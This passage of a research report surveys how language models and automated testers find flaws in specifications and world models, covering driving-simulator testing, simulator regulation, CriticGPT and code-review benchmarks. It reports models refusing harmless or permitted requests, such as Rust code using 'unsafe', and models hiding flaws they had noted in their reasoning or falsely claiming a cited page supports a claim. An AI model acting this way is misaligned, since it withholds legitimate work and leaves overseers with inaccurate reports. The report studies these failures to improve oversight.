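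Most of the other specifications also failed verification, but for the wrong reasons, or the tests could not classify them. The dangerous cases were those in which the faulty program passed. GPT-5.5 produced 33 of these. In 27, the specification described the faulty program's behavior instead of the required behavior, and the other six were just too weak. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the rates may be worse than in normal use.

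A critic can write its own specification from the stated requirement before looking at the author's controller, then compare the two specifications and look for a case where they differ. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that specifications written without the code were much harder to verify, but this matters less to a critic, which needs only one difference that reveals a fault.

Such comparisons can reveal errors in either document. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written contracts for 762 programming tasks against reference contracts. Of the contracts the verifier accepted, only 42.3 per cent raised no warnings when checked for triviality, tested on concrete examples and compared with the reference. Testing on examples was useful but let some faulty contracts through. The verifier could prove only 63.2 per cent of the contracts that passed this test equivalent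 to the reference, though some of the rest may also be equivalent, because a failed proof does not establish a difference.

The researchers then picked out 61 references that looked suspicious and judged that 36 of them probably had defects. In one case, 11 AI-written contracts had failed the comparison with the reference, but 10 of them were equivalent to it once a missing guarantee was restored. A referee who treated the original reference as correct would have wrongly rejected those 10 contracts.

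Critics' tests can also help authors write better specifications. Misu and colleagues showed coding agents how many wrong outputs their specifications rejected and how many correct ones they accepted. With this feedback, Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote adequate specifications for 75 per cent of tasks on one benchmark, up from 60 per cent, and for 41 per cent on another, up from 25 per cent, measured on tests it had not seen. Claude Code improved by less, and fewer of its specifications passed the verifier, because stronger specifications are harder to prove. The automatic measure of adequacy matched the judgement of two human raters for only 67 of 100 specifications, so authors who optimise for it will not always write specifications that people consider adequate.

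These studies cover short programs with clear purposes, which are easier to specify than a dam. On the Codeforces problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested. Its specifications passed every test for 77.8 per cent of 581 tasks, compared with 51 to 58 per cent for other leading models. Newer models will probably do better, but skill at programming does not guarantee skill at specification, because the models often failed to specify problems they could already solve.

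### Written rules for language models

Some specifications are in ordinary language, at level 2 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a long document that sets out how the company's language models should behave. No verifier can search such a document for contradictions, so Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, instead looked for requests on which different models behave differently.

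The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests in which satisfying one value would compromise the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. The researchers analysed more than 300,000 of these requests.

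Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the standard deviation of the scores measured disagreement. The models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

The researchers then asked three language models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, and took the majority verdict. All five answers failed in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, nearly five times as often. The rate was 0.7 per cent in the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7 per cent in those with the most, more than 13 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report these differences as "5–13×" higher violation rates, which cover only cases in which all five models failed.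 The share of scenarios in which at least one model failed rose by a smaller factor, from 24 to 82 per cent.

Disagreement among the five models can reveal an unclear rule, because OpenAI trained them all to follow the same document and an unclear rule leaves each model to settle the matter in its own way. If very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. In one example, refusing a request for risky information broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it broke a safety rule. These rules are written in ordinary language, but they conflict in the same way as the dam's limits, under which its level may not rise and its release may not exceed 400.

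Sometimes the models gave different answers that all complied with the specification. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules are too coarse to distinguish good answers from poor ones. The leeway could also be deliberate. A dam's specification may reasonably let the controller start opening the gate at either 48.4 or 48.5 metres, so two controllers that differ on this would not reveal a flaw in the specification.

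Models can disagree for reasons other than a fault in the specification. Some models refused a harmless request for code using "unsafe", a standard feature of the programming language Rust, apparently because the word misled them. That was the models' mistake, and rewriting the rules might not help. Models from different companies also follow different rules, so a difference between Claude and Gemini is weak evidence about either company's specification.

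The form of a question can also affect the result. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorse with the choices they make in dilemmas. The match between them changed greatly when the models could answer "depends". A critic who finds a disagreement should check that it persists when the question is asked in a different form.

Agreement among models does not show that a specification is sound. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they were supposed to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Either the models or the rules needed correction, and a critic who looked only for disagreement among models would have missed the problem.

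The judges are another weak point, since any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority verdict, but 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough. The judges could also call an answer "ambiguous", which the researchers counted as a failure. Part of the measured link between disagreement and failure therefore reflects unclear rules, as intended, rather than clear violations.

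### When no witness can settle the matter

A formal witness shows that a course of events belongs to *S*, the set the specification permits. To show a flaw, the critic must also establish that these events lie outside *A*, the set people would accept, and nobody has written *A* down. The lack of a written definition often doesn't matter in practice, because some outcomes are clearly unacceptable, such as a warning system that warns no one. In other cases, people agree that the specification permits the events but disagree about whether that is a flaw.

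For IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues produced a sabotaged server and a machine-checked proof that the specification allowed repeated execution. The developers agreed that it did and said they had known, but they did not consider it a bug. In their view, they had not promised protection against repeats, and applications could provide it themselves. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug, since most applications would expect the protection. Further proof could not have settled the dispute, because it was about what users were entitled to expect.

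The same requirement can be necessary in one problem and excessive in another. In Agarwal and colleagues' search problem, a specification that does not require the first matching position is too weak. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in which any matching position is acceptable, so a specification by Claude Opus 4.5 that required the first one was too strong. A critic who saw only the formulas could not tell which specification was too weak and which was too strong.

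When rules are written in ordinary language, even deciding what they permit can require human judgement. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a parent wants a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. A model supplied one that contained no false statements. One judge found it complied with the Model Spec, but another thought leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. The Model Spec did not specify whether an omission can count as inaccurate.

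The referee has to ask people to decide disputes like these, as with the village flood. The author can then record the disputed case beside the rule that settles it, so later critics can check whether the rule gives the verdict people chose.

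## What has adversarial testing in driving simulators shown?

A driving simulator is a world model written as a program. It takes the driving software's steering and braking commands and computes what the car, the other road users and the sensors do next. Developers depend on simulators because road testing is slow. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that showing a self-driving car kills no more often than human drivers do would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and that each software change may require new evidence. Engineers have therefore built programs that search simulators for dangerous scenes, and AI critics of a world model would face many of the same problems as these programs.

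### Two targets that are easy to confuse

Most of these searches are designed to find scenes in which the driving software fails, on the assumption that the simulator is right, whereas a critic of the world model looks for scenes in which the simulator is wrong. Both may begin with a simulated crash, but the crash alone cannot show whether the driving software or the simulator is at fault.

A simulator can make a scene look safe when the real car would fail in it, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. It can also produce a failure that would not happen in reality, which they call a false alarm.

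A search for crashes tends to miss the more dangerous kind of simulator error, which makes the car look safer than it is. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, some scenes that would end in a crash on the road look safe, so the search does not report them. To catch this error, testers have to try scenes in reality that the car passed in simulation. When the simulated brakes are too weak, the search finds crashes that could not happen on the road, and replaying them on a test track exposes the mistake.

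### Searching for the lowest score

Falsification means trying to break a formal rule. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) covers a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. The rule was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian must always be more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

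The search needs to know how close each run came to breaking the rule. For this rule, the robustness score is

*ρ* = (smallest distance during the run) − 2.5 metres.

A positive score means the run satisfied the rule, and a negative score means it broke the rule. One simulated run had a smallest distance of 4.05 metres and scored 1.55. Another came within 2.23 metres and scored −0.27. In more complicated rules, "always" takes the lowest score over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two scores.

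The search program picks values for the features of the scene that may vary, such as how long the pedestrian hesitates. It runs the simulator, computes the score, and tries new values close to those that scored lowest. Occasionally it tries values farther away so that it does not get stuck. It stops when it finds a negative score or runs out of time.

Fremont and colleagues randomly varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation, instead of using the score to guide the search. Of 1,294 simulated scenes, 2 per cent broke the rule. The failures followed no simple pattern, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them.

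### The most likely path to failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure, rather than the lowest score, which may come from a very unlikely event. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision avoidance system.

At each step of a simulation, the search program chooses a disturbance *x*, such as a sensor error or a sudden movement by a pedestrian. A separate model gives the probability *p*(*x*) of each disturbance in that situation. Among all the sequences that end in failure, the program looks for the one with the highest value of

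log *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + log *p*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + log *p*(*x<sub>T</sub>*).

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Early attempts rarely end in failure, so the program also subtracts a penalty that grows with how far an attempt missed. This gives it a direction to improve in.

A looser version drops the requirement of failure and trades likelihood against severity:

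score = log(probability) + *λ* × severity

where *λ* is a weight that the testers choose. Suppose that severity is the speed of impact in kilometres an hour, and that the search has found three scenes. With natural logarithms, their scores are as follows.

| Scene | Probability | Impact speed | Score, *λ* = 0.1 | Score, *λ* = 0.25 | Score, *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian pauses briefly | 1 in 20 | 0 | **−3.0** | −3.0 | −3.0 |
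| The pedestrian pauses for a long time | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | −4.9 | **−1.9** | 3.1 |
| The pedestrian turns back twice | 1 in 1,000,000 | 40 | −9.8 | −3.8 | **6.2** |

The search returns a scene in which nothing happens if the weight is too low, and a freak event if it is too high. Adaptive stress testing would select the long pause because that collision is the more likely of the two. When *λ* is 0.25, an extra 10 kilometres an hour makes up for a twelvefold drop in probability. Whether that trade-off is sensible depends on which dangers people care about, so those who set the safety specification should choose the weight.

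### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Testers can also train the simulated drivers around the car, rewarding them when the car fails. But almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the simulated drivers have very little to learn from. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real car on closed tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

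Adversarial traffic causes far more crashes than ordinary traffic, so the raw crash count has to be corrected. The standard correction weights each crash by the probability of its events in ordinary traffic divided by their probability in adversarial traffic.

Suppose that a dangerous cut-in happens on 1 in 10,000 ordinary trips, that the trained drivers raise this to 1 in 10, and that only cut-ins cause crashes. Each test crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 test trips produce 20 crashes, the estimated rate in ordinary traffic is 1 crash in 50,000 trips. It would take a million ordinary trips to produce the same 20 crashes, so the test is a thousand times faster.

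The estimate relies on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which comes from a model of how people drive. If real drivers cut in twice as often, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more test trips would not reveal the error. A critic would do better to check the traffic model against road data than to look for another crash.

### Impossible and unavoidable crashes

An adversary that can move other road users freely will soon produce impossible behaviour, such as a pedestrian accelerating to 60 kilometres an hour in one simulation step. It will also find crashes that are possible but that no driving software could prevent, such as when a pedestrian is placed one metre in front of a moving car. These crashes use up testing time without revealing anything about the software.

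Testers therefore restrict the adversary. They can limit speeds and accelerations to what people and vehicles can manage, or require the adversary's behavior to have a minimum probability under a model of normal traffic. To screen out unavoidable crashes, they can rerun each scene with a reference driver and keep only the crashes that this driver avoids. A competent human driver is a natural reference. The rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June require automated cars to perform at least as well as one, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

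Each restriction can make the search miss a real danger. Fremont and colleagues made their pedestrian walk in a straight line at one metre a second, so their search could not find a running child or someone who turns back. A traffic model based on ordinary driving may give a wrong-way driver a probability of zero, even though such drivers exist. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so adaptive stress testing would never select a wrong-way driver.

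Screening for avoidable crashes is risky too, because whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on when the reference driver takes over. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 5 metres ahead of a car doing 50 kilometres an hour. Even if the car reacts instantly and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop, and it hits the pedestrian at about 38 kilometres an hour. A reference driver who takes over when the pedestrian appears cannot stop in time either, so the testers would discard the crash as unavoidable. But the software had already made its mistake before the pedestrian was visible, by not slowing down to pass the van. At 30 kilometres an hour, the car would have stopped in 4.3 metres.

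A critic should treat these restrictions as assumptions of the world model and attack them like any others. It can do so only if testers record each crash they discard and why.

### Replaying simulated scenes on a track

Fremont and colleagues also checked their simulator against reality by recreating seven of the simulated scenes at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They had built the simulator as a detailed copy of part of the site. In the real tests, a car ran Apollo, an open-source driving program, and a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the car's path.

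| Result in simulation | Scenes | Runs on the track | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failing scenes | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with only safe scenes nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, the simulated failures recurred in 62.5 per cent of runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and the simulated passes recurred in 93.3 per cent. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests, since a scene that failed in simulation was about nine times as likely to go wrong on the track as one that passed. The rates are rough, because even if the eight runs of failing scenes were independent, their result would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere between about 25 and 90 per cent.

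The figure of 93.3 per cent still allows for many missed failures, because passes were so much more common than failures in simulation. If both rates held for all 1,294 simulated scenes, about 16 of the 26 failures would recur on the track, and about 85 of the 1,268 passes would fail there. The second number is probably much lower in reality, because Fremont and colleagues picked most of the passing scenes for the track tests for being close to failing ones. But even if only a small share of simulated passes failed on the track, they could still make up most of the real failures.

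Of the tests that passed in simulation, one failed on the track, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Another scene showed a much larger difference, with a distance of 14.38 metres on the track and 4.78 in simulation, but the car was safe in both. A critic who looked only for the largest difference would have reported this harmless one, whereas the differences that matter to a safety proof are those that turn a pass into a failure.

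A test can also give the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Recordings from the track suggested that the car hit the dummy because Apollo failed to detect it for at least a second. In another run of the same scene, the likely cause was poor planning, as the car switched between giving way and going first. Simpler simulators could not have produced the detection failure. *SimFusion* (2026) explains that they save time by giving the driving software the true positions of objects instead of simulated camera images, so they may miss perception failures.

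Some of the differences arose because a person started the dummy by hand. To separate these from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues measured the actual timings in four of the track runs and used them to simulate each run again five times. The car's real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 at the worst point, on a scale that combines metres and seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight slope badly.

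If an author could prove a small enough limit on this difference, a proof about the simulator would carry over to the real car. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough for that. The track tests also took eight people half a day to set up and another half-day for about 25 runs, so a critic who asks for real tests has to choose them carefully.

Later research has measured simulators' errors but has not established which ones change the result of a test. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the differences between driving simulators and reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and the safety of the outcome, and even those do not establish which errors matter.

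### Simulators that learn from video

Engineers wrote the physics of older simulators by hand, so a critic can read the equations. Newer simulators learn to generate the world from recordings. In February, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, introduced one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. The simulator produces matching camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with lasers. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written prompt, place other road users with a separate layout control, and test what would have happened if the car had driven differently. They can also create scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant in the road.

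This lets testers run adversarial tests on dangers they have no recording of, but it also leaves them without a recording to check the result against. For example, it is hard to tell whether a simulated elephant reacts to a car as a real one would.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned driving simulators, Vista and Epona, and found that the one that generated better-looking video was worse at following the car's commands. Realistic video is therefore not enough to make a simulator suitable for testing, since a test has to show what happens when the software brakes late or swerves.

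The cause may lie in the training data. Most recordings show what careful human drivers did, so a learned simulator has few examples of bad decisions and their consequences. If drivers in the recordings always braked for pedestrians, the simulator has no example of what happens when a car doesn't, and it might show the pedestrian stepping back. The dam's logs had a similar weakness, because they recorded only what human operators chose to do. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the general point that a model can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without being able to show how worsening visibility affects safety.

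Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a learned simulator.

| Level | What its developers must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | It generates coherent, stable video |
| 1 | Different actions by the car lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
| 2 | Its reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and it refuses to judge scenes outside them |
| 3 | When a test fails, they can tell whether the simulator or the driving software was at fault |
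| 4 | Within the stated conditions, results in simulation predict results in reality |

Only level 4 lets a pass in simulation count as evidence of safety. The list is also a good work plan for critics, who could try to refute each claim in turn. But it is still a proposal. Oefinger and colleagues measured only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2, and they acknowledge that there is still no general way to reliably detect when a scene is outside a simulator's competence.

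Companies publish little of this evidence. Waymo's announcement has many videos but no measurements of realism. Waabi, a rival, compares how its vehicle drives in matched real and simulated tests and reports a realism score of 99.7 per cent, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waymo told Axios that its simulator outperforms all others on internal benchmarks. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated tests. That demand is fair, but an average score would not meet it, because a simulator could score 99.7 per cent overall and still be wrong about most of the rare scenes that cause deaths.

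### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo already runs a system with parts that resemble an author, a world model and a critic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that generates worlds for training and testing the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates the driving. Waymo adapts a large model for each component and then trains a smaller one to imitate it, because the large models are too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

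The components work in two loops. In the first, the Driver learns in simulation by trial and error, with rewards and penalties for its actions. In the second, the Critic searches recordings of real driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo generates better responses to those situations and trains the Driver on them, then tests the new version in the Simulator while the Critic checks that the problem is gone. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

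Unlike the critics of a world model, Waymo's Critic evaluates the Driver, and Waymo does not describe it as checking whether the Simulator is realistic. But some of its findings could help with that check. If a car drives badly on a real street after passing similar scenes in simulation, comparing the recording with those scenes could show why the simulated results gave false confidence.

All three components also derive from the same model. If that model is wrong about how cyclists behave at junctions, the Driver may mispredict them, the Simulator may generate cyclists with the same wrong behaviour, and the Critic may fail to flag the error. Waymo has some protection against this, since a separate layer of software in the car checks the Driver's planned path, and the company also relies on real driverless miles, which it states no amount of simulation can replace. The real miles are the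 stronger safeguard because the behaviour of real cyclists doesn't depend on the model.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

European Union rules require car makers to justify the simulators they use to get a driverless car approved. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, manufacturers must explain their modelling assumptions, state the simulator's limits, and justify how far simulated results may differ from real ones. They must also estimate the uncertainty from the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and add safety margins to match. In March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for self-parking cars but left the simulator requirements unchanged.

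One provision of the EU rules comes close to requiring adversarial critique. The manufacturer must show that it explored the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour, so the simulator is a target as well as the driving software. But the provision appears among the checks for programming errors, and the manufacturer does the searching even though it has an incentive not to find problems. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the EU rules a useful baseline but finds them general and qualitative. It also notes that they assess models one at a time, while a full simulation combines many models.

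GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the EU and countries including China, Japan and the United States approved a global technical regulation on automated driving on 24 June. It also reports that a late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that authorities would judge whether the simulations are credible and could demand further tests, but that the draft sets no numerical performance standards. Each country still has to decide how to bring the regulation into its own law.

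A parallel UN regulation, under a different treaty, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027 because a notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Guidance on how to apply both sets of rules may follow in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, lets manufacturers predict some of their test results by simulation (*Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*, 2025). It then picks some of the test cases at random and runs them with a real car. This is a fair test of the simulator's general accuracy because the manufacturer cannot influence which cases are picked to favor those its simulator handles well.

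Random tests often miss rare errors, however. If a simulator is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, ten random tests have only a 40 per cent chance of including one. A critic could improve the odds by nominating cases where an error seems most likely, such as those where two independently built simulators disagree. Euro NCAP could run some of these alongside the random tests, and keep the results separate so that the nominated cases do not bias its estimate of the simulator's overall accuracy.

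## How good are language-model critics at finding flaws?

Programs that test driving simulators find failures by running scenes repeatedly, but a critic of a world model also has to read and judge its author's assumptions. Language models do this well when a flaw is obvious or when they can run a test. In 2026 experiments with subtler flaws, language models missed between a sixth and nine-tenths of them, depending on the model and the kind of flaw.

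Recall and precision measure a critic's performance. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. A critic that objects to every line has perfect recall but low precision, so the referee has to throw out most of its reports.

### Early experiments on summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. Human labellers found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they had up to eight of the model's critiques to draw on.

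Because the labellers might have been accepting bad critiques, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labellers found the flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The writers of these summaries judged 71 per cent of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73 per cent of the unassisted ones, so help increased recall with almost no loss of precision.

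The models also seemed to detect flaws that they did not state. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing the better one in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, with humans judging whether each stated flaw was real and how serious it was. On summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, by about the same margin for large and small models. The estimates also did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and a reading test.

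The gap doesn't prove that the models detected specific flaws and left them out of their critiques. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might mark an answer down because it recognises the style of a labeller whose answers are often poor, without having found anything wrong with the answer itself. That judgment wouldn't help a referee, who needs evidence of a specific flaw.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, added subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew where the bug was. OpenAI used the rankings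 to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries involved.

The best-known result is a 63 per cent preference rate on code with naturally occurring errors, but OpenAI has described the comparison in two ways. According to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports a 63 per cent preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's. Either way, the figure measures which critique people preferred, so it gives neither recall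 nor precision.

The experiment also showed how recall trades off against precision. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues turned this into a dial. Their system searched through 28 possible critiques of each piece of code and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + *w* × (number of passages criticised).

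Raising the weight *w* produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more false ones. The researchers did not know which value of *w* would be best for training ChatGPT. Adding a person helped more than changing *w*. Contractors who edited or deleted CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

### A code reviewer in daily use

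CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not run them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., December 2025) describes CriticGPT's successor, which reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. By October 2025, the successor was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. It did much better when it could access the whole repository (the project's full collection of code) and run programs, catching more critical problems and raising fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. Unlike adjusting CriticGPT's dial, these changes improved both recall and precision.

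The reviewer comments on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written changes. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. They don't measure recall, because the reviewer may have missed flaws in the 64 per cent of changes it didn't comment on. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code. The seven-point gap might mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at reviewing code from its own underlying model, or that people take less care over code they didn't write.

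A separate test gives more reason for concern about AI-written code. The researchers collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex found again with different amounts of computation. It found a large share even with little computation, but as computation decreased, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. If the same is true of world models, reviews that use little computation will be least reliable on the documents that AI systems write.

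### Flawed requests

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether models notice a problem when, unlike the code reviewer, they have not been told to look for one. It used 4,623 requests for recommendations of films, news, books, sports goods and local businesses, each with a faulty premise. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and four of Qwen3.5 each caught between 54 and 60 per cent of the faulty premises. Two older Llama 3.1 models caught about 20 per cent.

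In a further test, Chen and colleagues paired 400 of the faulty requests with sound versions. The models caught 49.45 per cent of the faulty premises and raised false alarms on only 0.55 per cent of the sound requests. The share they caught varied greatly with the kind of fault.

| Faulty premise | Example | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The user asks which weight bench is strong enough but gives no weight | 10.0% |
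| Contradiction | The request conflicts with itself or with the facts provided | 62.9% |
| Request outside the system's limits | The user wants something unsafe, or an action the system can't take | 67.2% |
| Unsupported requirement | The user wants a book in large type, but the catalogue doesn't record type size | 76.8% |

The 10 per cent figure is worrying because missing information resembles an omitted variable, but the figure may exaggerate the weakness. In the weight-bench example, the catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and none for the other. A helpful shop assistant might well recommend the first without asking questions, which RPCBench counts as a miss.

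The models had also noticed more than they reported. Chen and colleagues compared seven models' final answers with their earlier reasoning. The answers left out 27 per cent of the faulty premises noted in the reasoning, and 73 per cent of the missing information noted there. Their counts imply that the models noticed missing information in about 41 per cent of the cases where it was missing, then usually answered anyway. This is more direct evidence of unreported flaws than Saunders and colleagues had, because the models wrote the flaws down in their reasoning. A critic told to report every doubt would probably recover many of these flaws, but some of its doubts would be false alarms.

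When Chen and colleagues removed details unrelated to the fault, the models' combined score for detection and the quality of their diagnosis and response rose from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, improved with access to a whole repository. One likely reason is that the reviewer could choose which files to open, while the models in RPCBench received everything at once. A critic may therefore do better with a searchable archive of the dam's records than with all of them in its prompt.

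Flaws are even harder to find in problems with images. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed problems that mostly combined text and pictures, and the models pointed out 33.2 per cent of the flaws on average. GPT-5.1 pointed out only 31.7 per cent, but its explanations of those flaws scored an average of 1.79 out of 2. In both benchmarks, models that noticed a flaw could usually explain it, so most failures came from not noticing or not mentioning the flaw.

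### Real sources that do not support the claim

A critic also has to check that the grounds given for each assumption support it, much as lawyers check citations. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs and introduced errors of graded difficulty. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of them at two reasoning settings, were given a passage and the cited text and judged whether the text supported the claim.

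The models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the errors when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. When the replacement was another case cited in the same court opinion, they caught 74 to 93 per cent. When Verma kept the right case but changed the page number to a wrong one, they caught 37 to 61 per cent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs.

In one example, a passage quotes a ruling about a casino company to show that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page number to that of a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly stated the rule. About two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed came with a similar false claim about the page. In 92 per cent of those that involved a direct quotation, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary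 text search would have caught the error.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to check quotations and not to accept a page merely because it covered the right topic. With this prompt, every model caught more of the wrong-page errors but also raised more false alarms. Suppose a referee is assessing a world model that rests on 200 cited assumptions, 10 of which lack support in the cited sources, and that critics perform as they did on wrong-page errors in court opinions.

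| Critic | Flaws found, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 190 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 5.2 | 9.7 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 6.0 | 24.9 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, strict prompt | 7.3 | 37.1 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 66.3 | 8% |

In every row, most reports are false alarms because sound assumptions greatly outnumber flawed ones. Even a false alarm rate of 4.1 per cent, the lowest in the study, produces twice as many false reports as true ones. Verma concludes that the strict prompt made models more sceptical without making them more selective. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception because its recall rose much more than its false alarms.

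The trade-off depends on the task as well as the model. At the rates in RPCBench's paired test, the same 200 assumptions would produce about five true reports and one false alarm. But the models in RPCBench weren't looking for flaws, which probably kept their false alarms low. Many of the faults were also easier to see than a wrong page number.

### Planted flaws and incomplete lists

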